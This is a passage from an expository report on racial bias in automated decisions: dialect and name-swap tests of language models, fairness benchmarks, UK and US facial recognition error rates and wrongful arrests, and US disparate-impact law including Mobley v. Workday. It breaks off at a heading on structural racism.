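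The format of the question also affects dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in ratings between dialects grew when the prompt showed both versions of a tweet together, as it might when a model ranks applicants, and grew again when the prompt named the dialects. Hofmann, by contrast, found that open mentions of race drew kinder answers. The results may differ because naming a dialect is different from naming a race, and developers may have trained models to be careful only about race.

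### What the gap measures

Besides race and class, a name can suggest education, citizenship and often age, because names go in and out of fashion. A college also signals more than race. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Prestige or location might have explained this, so they identified a pattern of activity inside the models that distinguished Black from white people in unrelated examples, and neutralised it. The gap mostly disappeared, which is fairly strong evidence that the models were responding to race.

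Results from dialect tests are harder to interpret because dialect changes the writing itself. An employer hiring someone to write to clients might reasonably prefer standard English, but that preference would not justify convicting a defendant. Hofmann and colleagues also found that a general bias against dialects or misspelt text could not adequately explain their results.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared the results of signalling a user's race by name, dialect, chat history or an explicit statement. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, results from at least one signal indicated that the model favoured Black users, while results from another indicated the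 opposite. An auditor who used only one signal would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of signals about a third of the time.

Part of the reason is that models often fail to infer race from names. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for only 9% to 36% of prompts with Black names, depending on the list of names. Suppose a model recognises 20% of Black applicants from their names and accepts those applicants 10 percentage points less often. The measured gap would be only 2 points, but an applicant whose résumé made her race obvious would face the full 10.

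But a model can also respond to a signal without linking it to race. OLMo 2, an open-source model, never predicted that a writer of African American English was Black, but it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. In legal terms, this looks more like disparate impact than disparate treatment, though Hu's account of race would make that distinction less clear.

The gap, like error rates, also depends on how many applicants are close to the cutoff. Suppose a Black name lowers the probability of "yes" by two percentage points for every applicant, and the software takes the more likely answer. Only applicants whose probability would otherwise be between 50% and 52% lose an interview, so a test with uniformly strong résumés would find no gap. This may be one reason a gap returned with the instruction to accept only the top 10%, although Karvonen and Marks did not test that explanation.

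### When the same answer is the wrong answer

All these tests assume that race should not affect the answer. That is reasonable for a phone interview but not for every question. In the diabetes example, patients of the same age and weight had different risks depending on race, so a model that correctly gave them different advice could fail a name-swap test.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded treating groups identically. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for a distinction between groups. One asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, which US law allows. They score a model in two ways:

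Difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

Contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike)

A model that draws correct distinctions on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for one, and also draws distinctions on 200 questions that do not, scores 0.60 (600/1,000) and 0.75 (600/800). GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on these two measures. Telling models to avoid bias usually reduced their difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

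Half of the benchmark concerns values rather than facts, for example whether more effort should go into recruiting Black Americans into a profession where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes such efforts would score badly even if they knew about all the differences between groups. Wang and colleagues accept that people can contest these items, and advise users to pick the parts of the benchmark that fit their purpose.

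In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can often tell when a situation calls for different treatment but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to make that judgment before answering. This produced the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. They used only the benchmark's questions about values, so the improvement is partly closer agreement with its authors.

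### Testing the system an employer or hospital will use

An employer checking whether its screening tool discriminates should test it with the same model version, instructions, job advertisement and selection rate it will use on real applicants. If the tool ranks people, testing yes-or-no answers is a poor substitute for testing its rankings. The mismatch can be worse in medicine. A clinician who reviewed the emergency cases in *AgentFairBench* (2026), the source of Vohra and Ravikiran's profiles, objected that triage decides who is seen first and does not turn patients away. The yes-or-no format therefore tested a decision that triage staff do not make.

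The test also needs several names for each group, along with other signals such as colleges and dialect. The employer should look at each result separately because an average could hide gaps in opposite directions. Repeating identical requests would show how much the answers vary by chance. The employer can then check the test by planting a known gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 in their emergency rankings, their method measured 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. If such a test finds no gap, there may still be a small one.

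Mistakes in assembling a test can also create a gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, ratings for Black names seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to those for other names. But the groups had been rated on different applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 points once the researchers compared matching applications.

If a recruiter makes the final choice, the employer needs to test the recruiter and the model together, for instance by randomly changing the name before the model writes its summary and recording whom the recruiter picks. This test still misses disparities caused by the parts of the résumé it holds fixed. A model that rejects anyone with a year out of work will treat identical résumés from Emily and Lakisha the same way. But if a larger share of the employer's Black applicants than its white applicants have such a gap, the model will reject a larger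 share of them. The employer has to compare selection rates among its real applicants to find this disparity, and it needs evidence on whether a year out of work predicts job performance to judge whether the disparity is justified.

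## Facial recognition: unequal error rates and their use by police

Facial recognition mostly avoids the problem of biased outcome records, because a tester who took the photographs knows whether two of them show the same person. A racial gap in false matches means that the software is worse at telling people apart within some racial groups than within others. The gap can't come from different rates of default or arrest, as it could in the loan example.

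Facial recognition software reduces each face to a set of numbers and gives every pair of faces a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a match. A false match occurs when it matches photographs of two different people, and a miss occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses.

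The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes two uses of facial recognition. One-to-one matching checks a claimed identity, as when a border gate compares a traveller with her passport photo. One-to-many matching compares one picture, called the probe, with a whole database, as when police try to name someone in security footage. Someone whose phone fails to recognise her can try again, but a false match in a police search can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

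### Small error rates in large databases

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms. Its *FRTE Demographics* compares racial groups at a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or three in every 100,000 comparisons between different people. UK police can search about 19 million custody photographs. At that false match rate, a search for someone who isn't in the database would return 570 wrong photographs (19,000,000 × 0.00003), and even a rate of one in a million would return 19.

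The same threshold can also treat races differently. Suppose it gives a false match rate of 1 in a million between two white men and 23 in a million between two Black men. Police search for a man who is not in the database, which holds 100,000 photographs of men of his race. If we ignore matches across races, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − false match rate)^100,000

This comes to about 10% if he is white and 90% if he is Black. NIST cautions that some search programs don't make separate comparisons, so their error rates need their own tests.

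### The American tests

Public concern grew after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper, found that software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph was much less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from recognising individuals, so the paper did not measure false matches.

NIST did so the following year in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. According to the study's summary, reposted by Explore AI Ethics (2019), the main result was that racial and other demographic gaps were much larger for false matches than for misses, and appeared in many algorithms but not all. Supporters of the technology emphasised the exceptions. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) pointed out that the most accurate identification algorithms had "undetectable"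 differences between groups. That is a good reason to choose those algorithms, but it does not help people whose police force uses another one.

Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best algorithm in March 2026 missed about one in 500 true matches between mugshots when set to make one false match in a million. The miss rate rose to about one in 30 for harder comparisons between visa photographs and pictures from an airport-style kiosk.

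Racial gaps remain. In NIST's figures from March 2025, the ten best algorithms on average made false matches about 23 times as often for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The most accurate one falsely matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The larger ratio is less reliable because it compares two small groups, and mislabelled photographs or differences in cameras between countries could inflate both ratios. NIST also uses country of origin as a stand-in for race. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5. Some developers have reduced the gap in successive versions of their software, while others have let it grow.

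### The British police search tool

UK police search the Police National Database with software from Cognitec. They were still using a version from 2020 when the government published a test of it in December 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software by using photographs of 401 volunteers to search for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteers came mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and some were police cadets. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513.

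The table gives the percentage of those searches that found the right person at each threshold. The other columns give the percentage of searches for an absent person that returned somebody anyway.

| Threshold | Right person found | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
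| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 6.2 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 8.4 | 14.9 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 26.8 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of false matches for both sexes together was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Nearly all the false matches for Black people involved women, which a comparison by race alone would not show. Because the test included only 60 Black women, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white women.

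Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the ratio between the false match rates for Black and white people from more than 100 to about 4, because the white rate starts so close to zero. But the gap between the rates grows from about 5 percentage points to 39. The lower threshold produces many more false matches for everyone, although it would seem fairer to someone who looked only at ratios.

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it found 86.9% of Black volunteers, compared with 91.3% of white volunteers and 97.9% of Asian volunteers. A strict threshold therefore protects innocent people of every race, but the software misses a larger share of Black suspects and would miss a larger share of Black people whom police were trying to find for their own safety.

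These rates come from clear photographs. Security footage is often blurred, and the real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test. The laboratory also points out that a false match harms someone in the database, not the person in the probe. The two people usually, but not always, belong to the same group.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) mildly described the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". It also reported that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the racial gaps appear.

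Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known of the bias for more than a year. The chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for matches, and the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the next month. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, and a rape or murder inquiry might have needed them. But the percentages don't show how many were correct, and the chiefs needed to know that to weigh the lost leads against the reduction in bias.

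The UK's data regulator, the ICO, had not known either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The Home Office says this algorithm can run without significant demographic differences.

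In November 2026, the UK police inspectorate reported 291,341 facial recognition searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. But possible matches are often useless. An older Scottish review, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, about 2%. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) says the inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, and that some investigators did not know that a result was a lead rather than evidence.

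### How a candidate becomes a suspect

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* puts the number higher. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed the suspect wasn't pregnant. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent almost six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been.

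More cases emerged from Florida in June 2026. Common Dreams reports that Jalil Richardson, accused of stealing a vehicle, spent over 50 days in jail until time sheets showed that he had been at work in North Carolina. The sheriff's office replied that facial recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox".

That month Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old crab fisherman, sued over his own arrest. His case, as he describes it, shows how a candidate can become a suspect.

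Someone had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, and a sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance photos through a search system. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the system returned Dillon with a similarity score of 93%. The score measures how alike two pictures look, not the chance that they show the same person, and in a large database several strangers may look very alike.

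An investigator telephoned Dillon in December 2023, and he denied ever having been to Jacksonville Beach, according to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*. A restaurant employee picked his photograph from a lineup. Police then obtained a warrant using only the facial recognition match and the employee's statement, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. The lineup may have added little evidence, because the software had already selected Dillon for his resemblance to the suspect, and a witness could easily pick him for the same reason.

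Police had better evidence available. The suspect was a regular at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away, and a search of licence-plate cameras had found no trace of his car nearby. The ACLU of Florida says that police left these facts out of the warrant application. Deputies arrested him in August 2024, eight months after the telephone call.

The search returned the wrong man, which will sometimes happen when a search returns lookalikes. On this account, the failure was in the investigation between the match and the warrant. Several of the other cases look similar, since police could have cleared the person before the arrest on the basis of a pregnancy, a work record or an alibi in another state.

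The documented wrongful arrests are too few to show how much the software's unequal error rates contributed to them. A higher false match rate for Black people would lead to more wrongful arrests of Black people, but so would a database with more of their photographs, or officers who checked their alibis less carefully. No one can calculate a rate of wrongful arrest from the public cases either, because a defendant may never learn that police used a face search.

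### Equal accuracy and unequal suspicion

Suppose that a developer removed the racial gap entirely, so that any two people of the same race had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. A town has 50,000 Black and 50,000 white adults. Because of past arrests, police hold photographs of 10,000 of the Black adults and 5,000 of the white ones. They run 2,000 searches for Black suspects and 1,000 for white suspects, none of whom is in the database. The expected numbers of false matches are

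Black residents: 2,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 20

White residents: 1,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 5

Even when the software is equally accurate across races, Black residents face four times as many false matches, because the effects of having twice as many photographs and twice as many searches multiply. If the software also made false matches 23 times as often for Black people, their 20 false matches would become 460. Accuracy matters a great deal, but equalising it would not equalise the risk of wrongful suspicion.

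In its test of the Cognitec software, the National Physical Laboratory reweighted its searches for people absent from the database to match the race and sex of people whom police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black people made up about 25% of the top-ranked false candidates, although they accounted for 10% of the arrests. When the laboratory weighted all six groups equally instead, Black people's share was 49%. It concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect each group's share more than the algorithm's bias does.

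Another objection concerns whose photographs are in the database. In *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, Wilding and Milmo report that the UK database includes many people who were never charged. The 2026 inspection also found custody images that forces should have deleted. Someone arrested without good reason years ago can therefore appear in every later search, unlike a neighbour who was never arrested.

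Officers also choose whom to scan. In 2025 South Wales Police used a phone app to check the faces of 271 people, 24% of whom were from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Ethnic minorities make up 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there. The sample is small, and neither comparison shows whom officers had good reason to check, but better software wouldn't change whom they choose to scan. In the United States, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid put its facial recognition cameras mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, where false matches led staff to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl.

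Facial recognition does help police catch criminals, as its supporters argue. New York police made 2,878 arrests with its help in the first five years they used it. A UK government *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man who admitted burgling 79 properties after a face search identified him. These cases show that searches produce leads, but not how many of the same people police would have caught anyway or how many innocent people they questioned. London's police say that live cameras in Croydon scanned almost half a million faces with one false alert. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation. The figure is impressive if it is right, but a single error can't show whether the software's error rates differ by race.

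Police forces also rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigator review every possible match. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that the software is often better than people at comparing faces and tends to fail on hard pictures, so a reviewer may not be able to spot the error by looking. An alibi or a car's location is a better check because it doesn't depend on resemblance.

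The UK Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (November 2026) promised a law with specific duties for police and an independent body to enforce standards. That body will need to know who was returned as a possible match, what officers did next and whether the match was right, but the inspectors found that forces did not always record their searches.

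## Disparate impact: the legal test and its disputed future

A screening tool that rejects everyone with a year out of work applies the same rule to all applicants, and its maker may never have thought about race. US law can still hold an employer liable for using it if the rule excludes Black applicants at a higher rate without good reason. The Supreme Court established this in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs, in a state that had long sent Black children to inferior segregated schools. The lower courts had found no racist purpose, but the Supreme Court ruled the requirements unlawful because the company couldn't show that they had anything to do with the work.

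### Three steps

In 1991 Congress wrote the test into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. A case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a racial disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

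The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) divides the first step into showing a significant disparity, identifying a specific practice, and proving that the practice caused the disparity. The practice is hard to identify when a model combines hundreds of features, but the 1991 law lets an applicant treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

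Any gap in selection rates violates statistical parity, but under the disparate impact test a gap only obliges the employer to justify the practice that caused it. The law firm Parsons Behle (2026) gives the example of requiring workers to be able to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men. A warehouse might be able to defend that rule, but a call centre could not.

Employers usually defend a test by validating it, which means showing that people with higher scores do the job better. The result depends on how they measure job performance, since a model that has learned managers' bias will look valid when the employer checks it against the same managers' ratings.

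### The four-fifths rule

Since 1978, the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have offered a rule of thumb for the opening step. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. Here are three invented cases:

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Ratio |
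|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer's test | 60 of 200 (30%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Large employer's test | 6,000 of 20,000 (30%) | 2,700 of 10,000 (27%) | 0.90 |
| Automated fraud check | 9,800 of 10,000 (98%) | 9,200 of 10,000 (92%) | 0.94 |

The small employer fails the rule, but if race made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Three more successful Black applicants would bring the ratio to 0.80. The large employer passes, although chance would almost never produce a gap like its own. The guidelines partly allow for this, since a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice. The fraud check also passes comfortably because the rule compares pass rates, even though the check rejects Black applicants at four times the rate of white ones (8% versus 2%).

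### The search for a less discriminatory model

The final step of the test suits algorithms because a developer can build hundreds of models for the same task. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, points out that competing models may perform equally well overall but give different predictions about individuals. In lending, this is the basis of the search for "less discriminatory alternatives".

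Suppose Alicia's lender compares two models on 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. One uses savings and the other rent payment records. The two kinds of data predict default about equally well, but Black applicants have less in savings, partly because of past discrimination.

| | Model using savings | Model using rent payments |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 450 | 500 |
| White applicants approved | 600 | 590 |
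| Ratio of approval rates | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Defaults among approved applicants | 63 of 1,050 (6.0%) | 65 of 1,090 (6.0%) |

A lender that knew about the rent model would struggle to explain why it needed the other one. In practice, developers can use software to train many models with different features and settings, discard those that predict too poorly, and compare racial gaps among the rest. They need to know or estimate each applicant's race to make the comparison, even if no model uses race to score anyone.

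One objection is that choosing a model for its racial results is itself discrimination. Under the rent model, for example, ten fewer white applicants get loans. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam because too few Black firefighters had scored well enough. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been unlawful. *Race-Aware Algorithms* answers that no single correct model exists beforehand, so no applicant is entitled to the result a particular model would have given. This answer is persuasive while a lender is still designing its model, but weaker once people have applied and received their scores, as the New Haven firefighters had.

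Another difficulty is that the statutes do not specify how much accuracy a lender must give up. If the rent model's default rate were 6.5%, a lender with thin profits would say that the model did not meet the business need. Applicants would also struggle to prove that a better model exists, because the lender has the data.

A search can also turn up improvements that are due only to chance. Suppose a lender compares 100 candidate models with its current one, and each candidate reaches a different decision from the current model on 100 of the 1,000 Black applicants. If no candidate is actually better for Black applicants, each has about a 3% chance of approving at least 20 more of them than the current model does, but the chance that at least one candidate will do so is about 94% if their results are independent. The lender should therefore test the best candidate on applicants who were not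 part of the comparison.

A higher approval ratio is not always a better result. Coots and colleagues' race-blind model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default, and correcting the error would have reduced their approvals. A search for the highest ratio alone might favour models with this kind of error, which could leave borrowers with debts they can't repay.

### New York's audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, notify candidates and post a summary of the results. The summary gives the selection rate for each race, each sex and combinations of the two, and the ratio of each rate to the highest group's rate. If the tool produces scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median.

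The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool. A ratio based on the median can also miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black candidates apply, and 520 white and 480 Black candidates score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 75 of them are white, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33.

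Few employers seem to publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool does not qualify, since publishing the ratio would give rejected candidates evidence they could use in court.

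Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, citing misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the posted audits. The auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's consumer department had found only one. The department has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. It can fine repeat offenders up to $1,500 for each day of unlawful use.

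### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in San Francisco may show how the doctrine applies to a company that sells hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. BIN's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports his claim that he applied for more than 100 jobs with Workday's customers and got none. His résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have signalled his race. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

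In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him pursue claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability. She held that a vendor could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had delegated some of its applicant screening to the vendor. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

According to the 2025 order, one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In that order, the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim about age. She decided only that the allegations were similar enough for people to receive notice of the case, and did not weigh the evidence. The collective claim does not include the race claims.

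The 2026 rulings mostly decided which claims can go forward. On March 6 the judge held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to HR Dive (2026). She dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs try again. They succeeded on June 22, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The judge let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She let the disability claim proceed on the theory that information such as medical leave or gaps in employment can act as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. In July she refused Workday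 an immediate appeal on the age question, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

On September 14 the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action. They allege that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing workforces and so reproduces old biases, which Workday denies. Workday replied on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that for most of the 15,000 people in the age collective there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also wants the judge to break up the collective, and she will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

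No court has yet decided whether the tools disadvantage Black applicants, and the public evidence can't settle the question. BIN reports that in 2024 applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product and employers made more than 27 million offers. If every application had that average chance of about 7.6%, about one in 2,600 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. But if Mobley's chance was 2% each time, perhaps because he applied for competitive jobs, he would have had a 13% chance of getting none. A run of rejections is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that race was the cause.

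Workday's own comparison is no better. The company notes that the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from both the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not, but most applications anywhere end that way. It would be more informative to check whether the gap between Black and white applicants' success rates is wider at employers that use the features, among similarly qualified people applying for similar jobs.

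### The withdrawal of federal enforcement

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, supported Mobley early in the case but has since reversed its position on disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump in April 2025 ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, and that the EEOC deleted its guidance on hiring software.

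On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its hiring rules. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines themselves had by then gone to the White House for review.

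None of this repeals Title VII. The law firm Ogletree Deakins stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue, and that the three steps are in the statute. Employers would lose the government's accepted method for proving that a test is job-related, though courts may continue to use it.

Courts may not accept the April 2026 rule that dropped disparate impact for credit. In housing, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015, and an agency cannot overrule that decision. The federal retreat matters more for organisations that receive federal money, including many police forces. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from the rules for its grant recipients. Private individuals have been unable to sue under such rules since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so only the department could enforce them.

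### Racial balancing or hidden barriers

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a disparity should matter only as evidence. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes the office as saying that disparate impact should serve to "smoke out intentional discrimination", with liability only where the effects strongly suggest intent. Otherwise, the Justice Department argues, employers who fear being sued over unequal results will start choosing people by race. The small employer in the table could satisfy the four-fifths rule by passing three more Black applicants regardless of their scores, or by failing eight more white ones, and either would probably be cheaper than a validation study.

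Disparate-impact liability does put pressure on employers to use quotas, but the law already limits that pressure. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or cut-offs by race, and it does not require anyone to give preferences to correct a racial imbalance. In its 2015 housing decision, the Supreme Court told judges to insist on proof that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, partly so that defendants would not resort to quotas. An employer that can show its test measures ability to do the job should win unless someone finds a better test. The pressure is greatest when a useful test is hard to validate. Rescinding the guidelines could therefore increase the pressure, because employers would still be liable but would have less official help in proving their defence.

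Defenders of disparate impact reply that requiring proof of intent would miss too much discrimination. Duke Power would probably have won if the plaintiffs had needed to prove a racist motive. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, a court could infer a motive from a pointless requirement that excludes many Black applicants, but employers also keep pointless requirements out of habit. Intent is even harder to prove when software makes the decision, because a model has no motives and there may be nobody at the company who knows which features cause the disparity. Mobley's case survived only because he did not have to prove intent.

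This part of the dispute depends on what discrimination means. If it means only worse treatment because of race, then critics are right that disparate impact should serve only to uncover hidden motives. But the employer's motive is irrelevant if needless barriers that fall on one race are also wrong. Defenders of disparate impact have the stronger argument about the statute, since Congress wrote the three steps into Title VII without requiring intent. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether the Constitution allows this, and it still has not decided.

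### States, and the data needed to find a disparity

Some states have gone further while federal agencies have pulled back. Mills reports that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Since October, employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves by saying they used an automated tool to make the decision, though the state's civil rights commission may consider their efforts to test it for bias. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required employers that use high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. HR Dive expected it to take effect at the end of June 2026, but the state replaced it in May. Mills says the duty of reasonable care survives, but the same article gives an outdated start date for the original law, so its account of the replacement deserves some caution.

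These laws are hard to use without data on race. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted to end a 60-year-old rule requiring large numbers of companies to report the make-up of their workforces, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Those reports cover employees but not rejected applicants, so they could never show a selection rate. Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC also plans to stop requiring employers to keep records that allow analysis of hiring procedures by race, a less noticed proposal that may matter more. If an employer stopped keeping those records, applicants would find it harder to show a disparity, and the employer would find it harder to disprove one.

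EU data protection law generally restricts developers' use of data on ethnic origin, even to look for bias. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act made an exception for high-risk systems, which include most tools for hiring and credit scoring. Developers of these systems may use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, such as synthetic records, would not work. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

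## Structural racism and the case against parity measures

With good data on race, a regulator can compare how one lender or employer treats different groups. Alicia's complaint that lending software deepens racial inequality is harder to check this way, because it concerns how the lender's refusal combines with what schools, landlords, employers and earlier lenders did to her family. Writers on structural racism hold that much racism consists of such combinations, and some conclude that fairness metrics can't be used to determine whether an algorithm discriminates.

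### What makes racism structural

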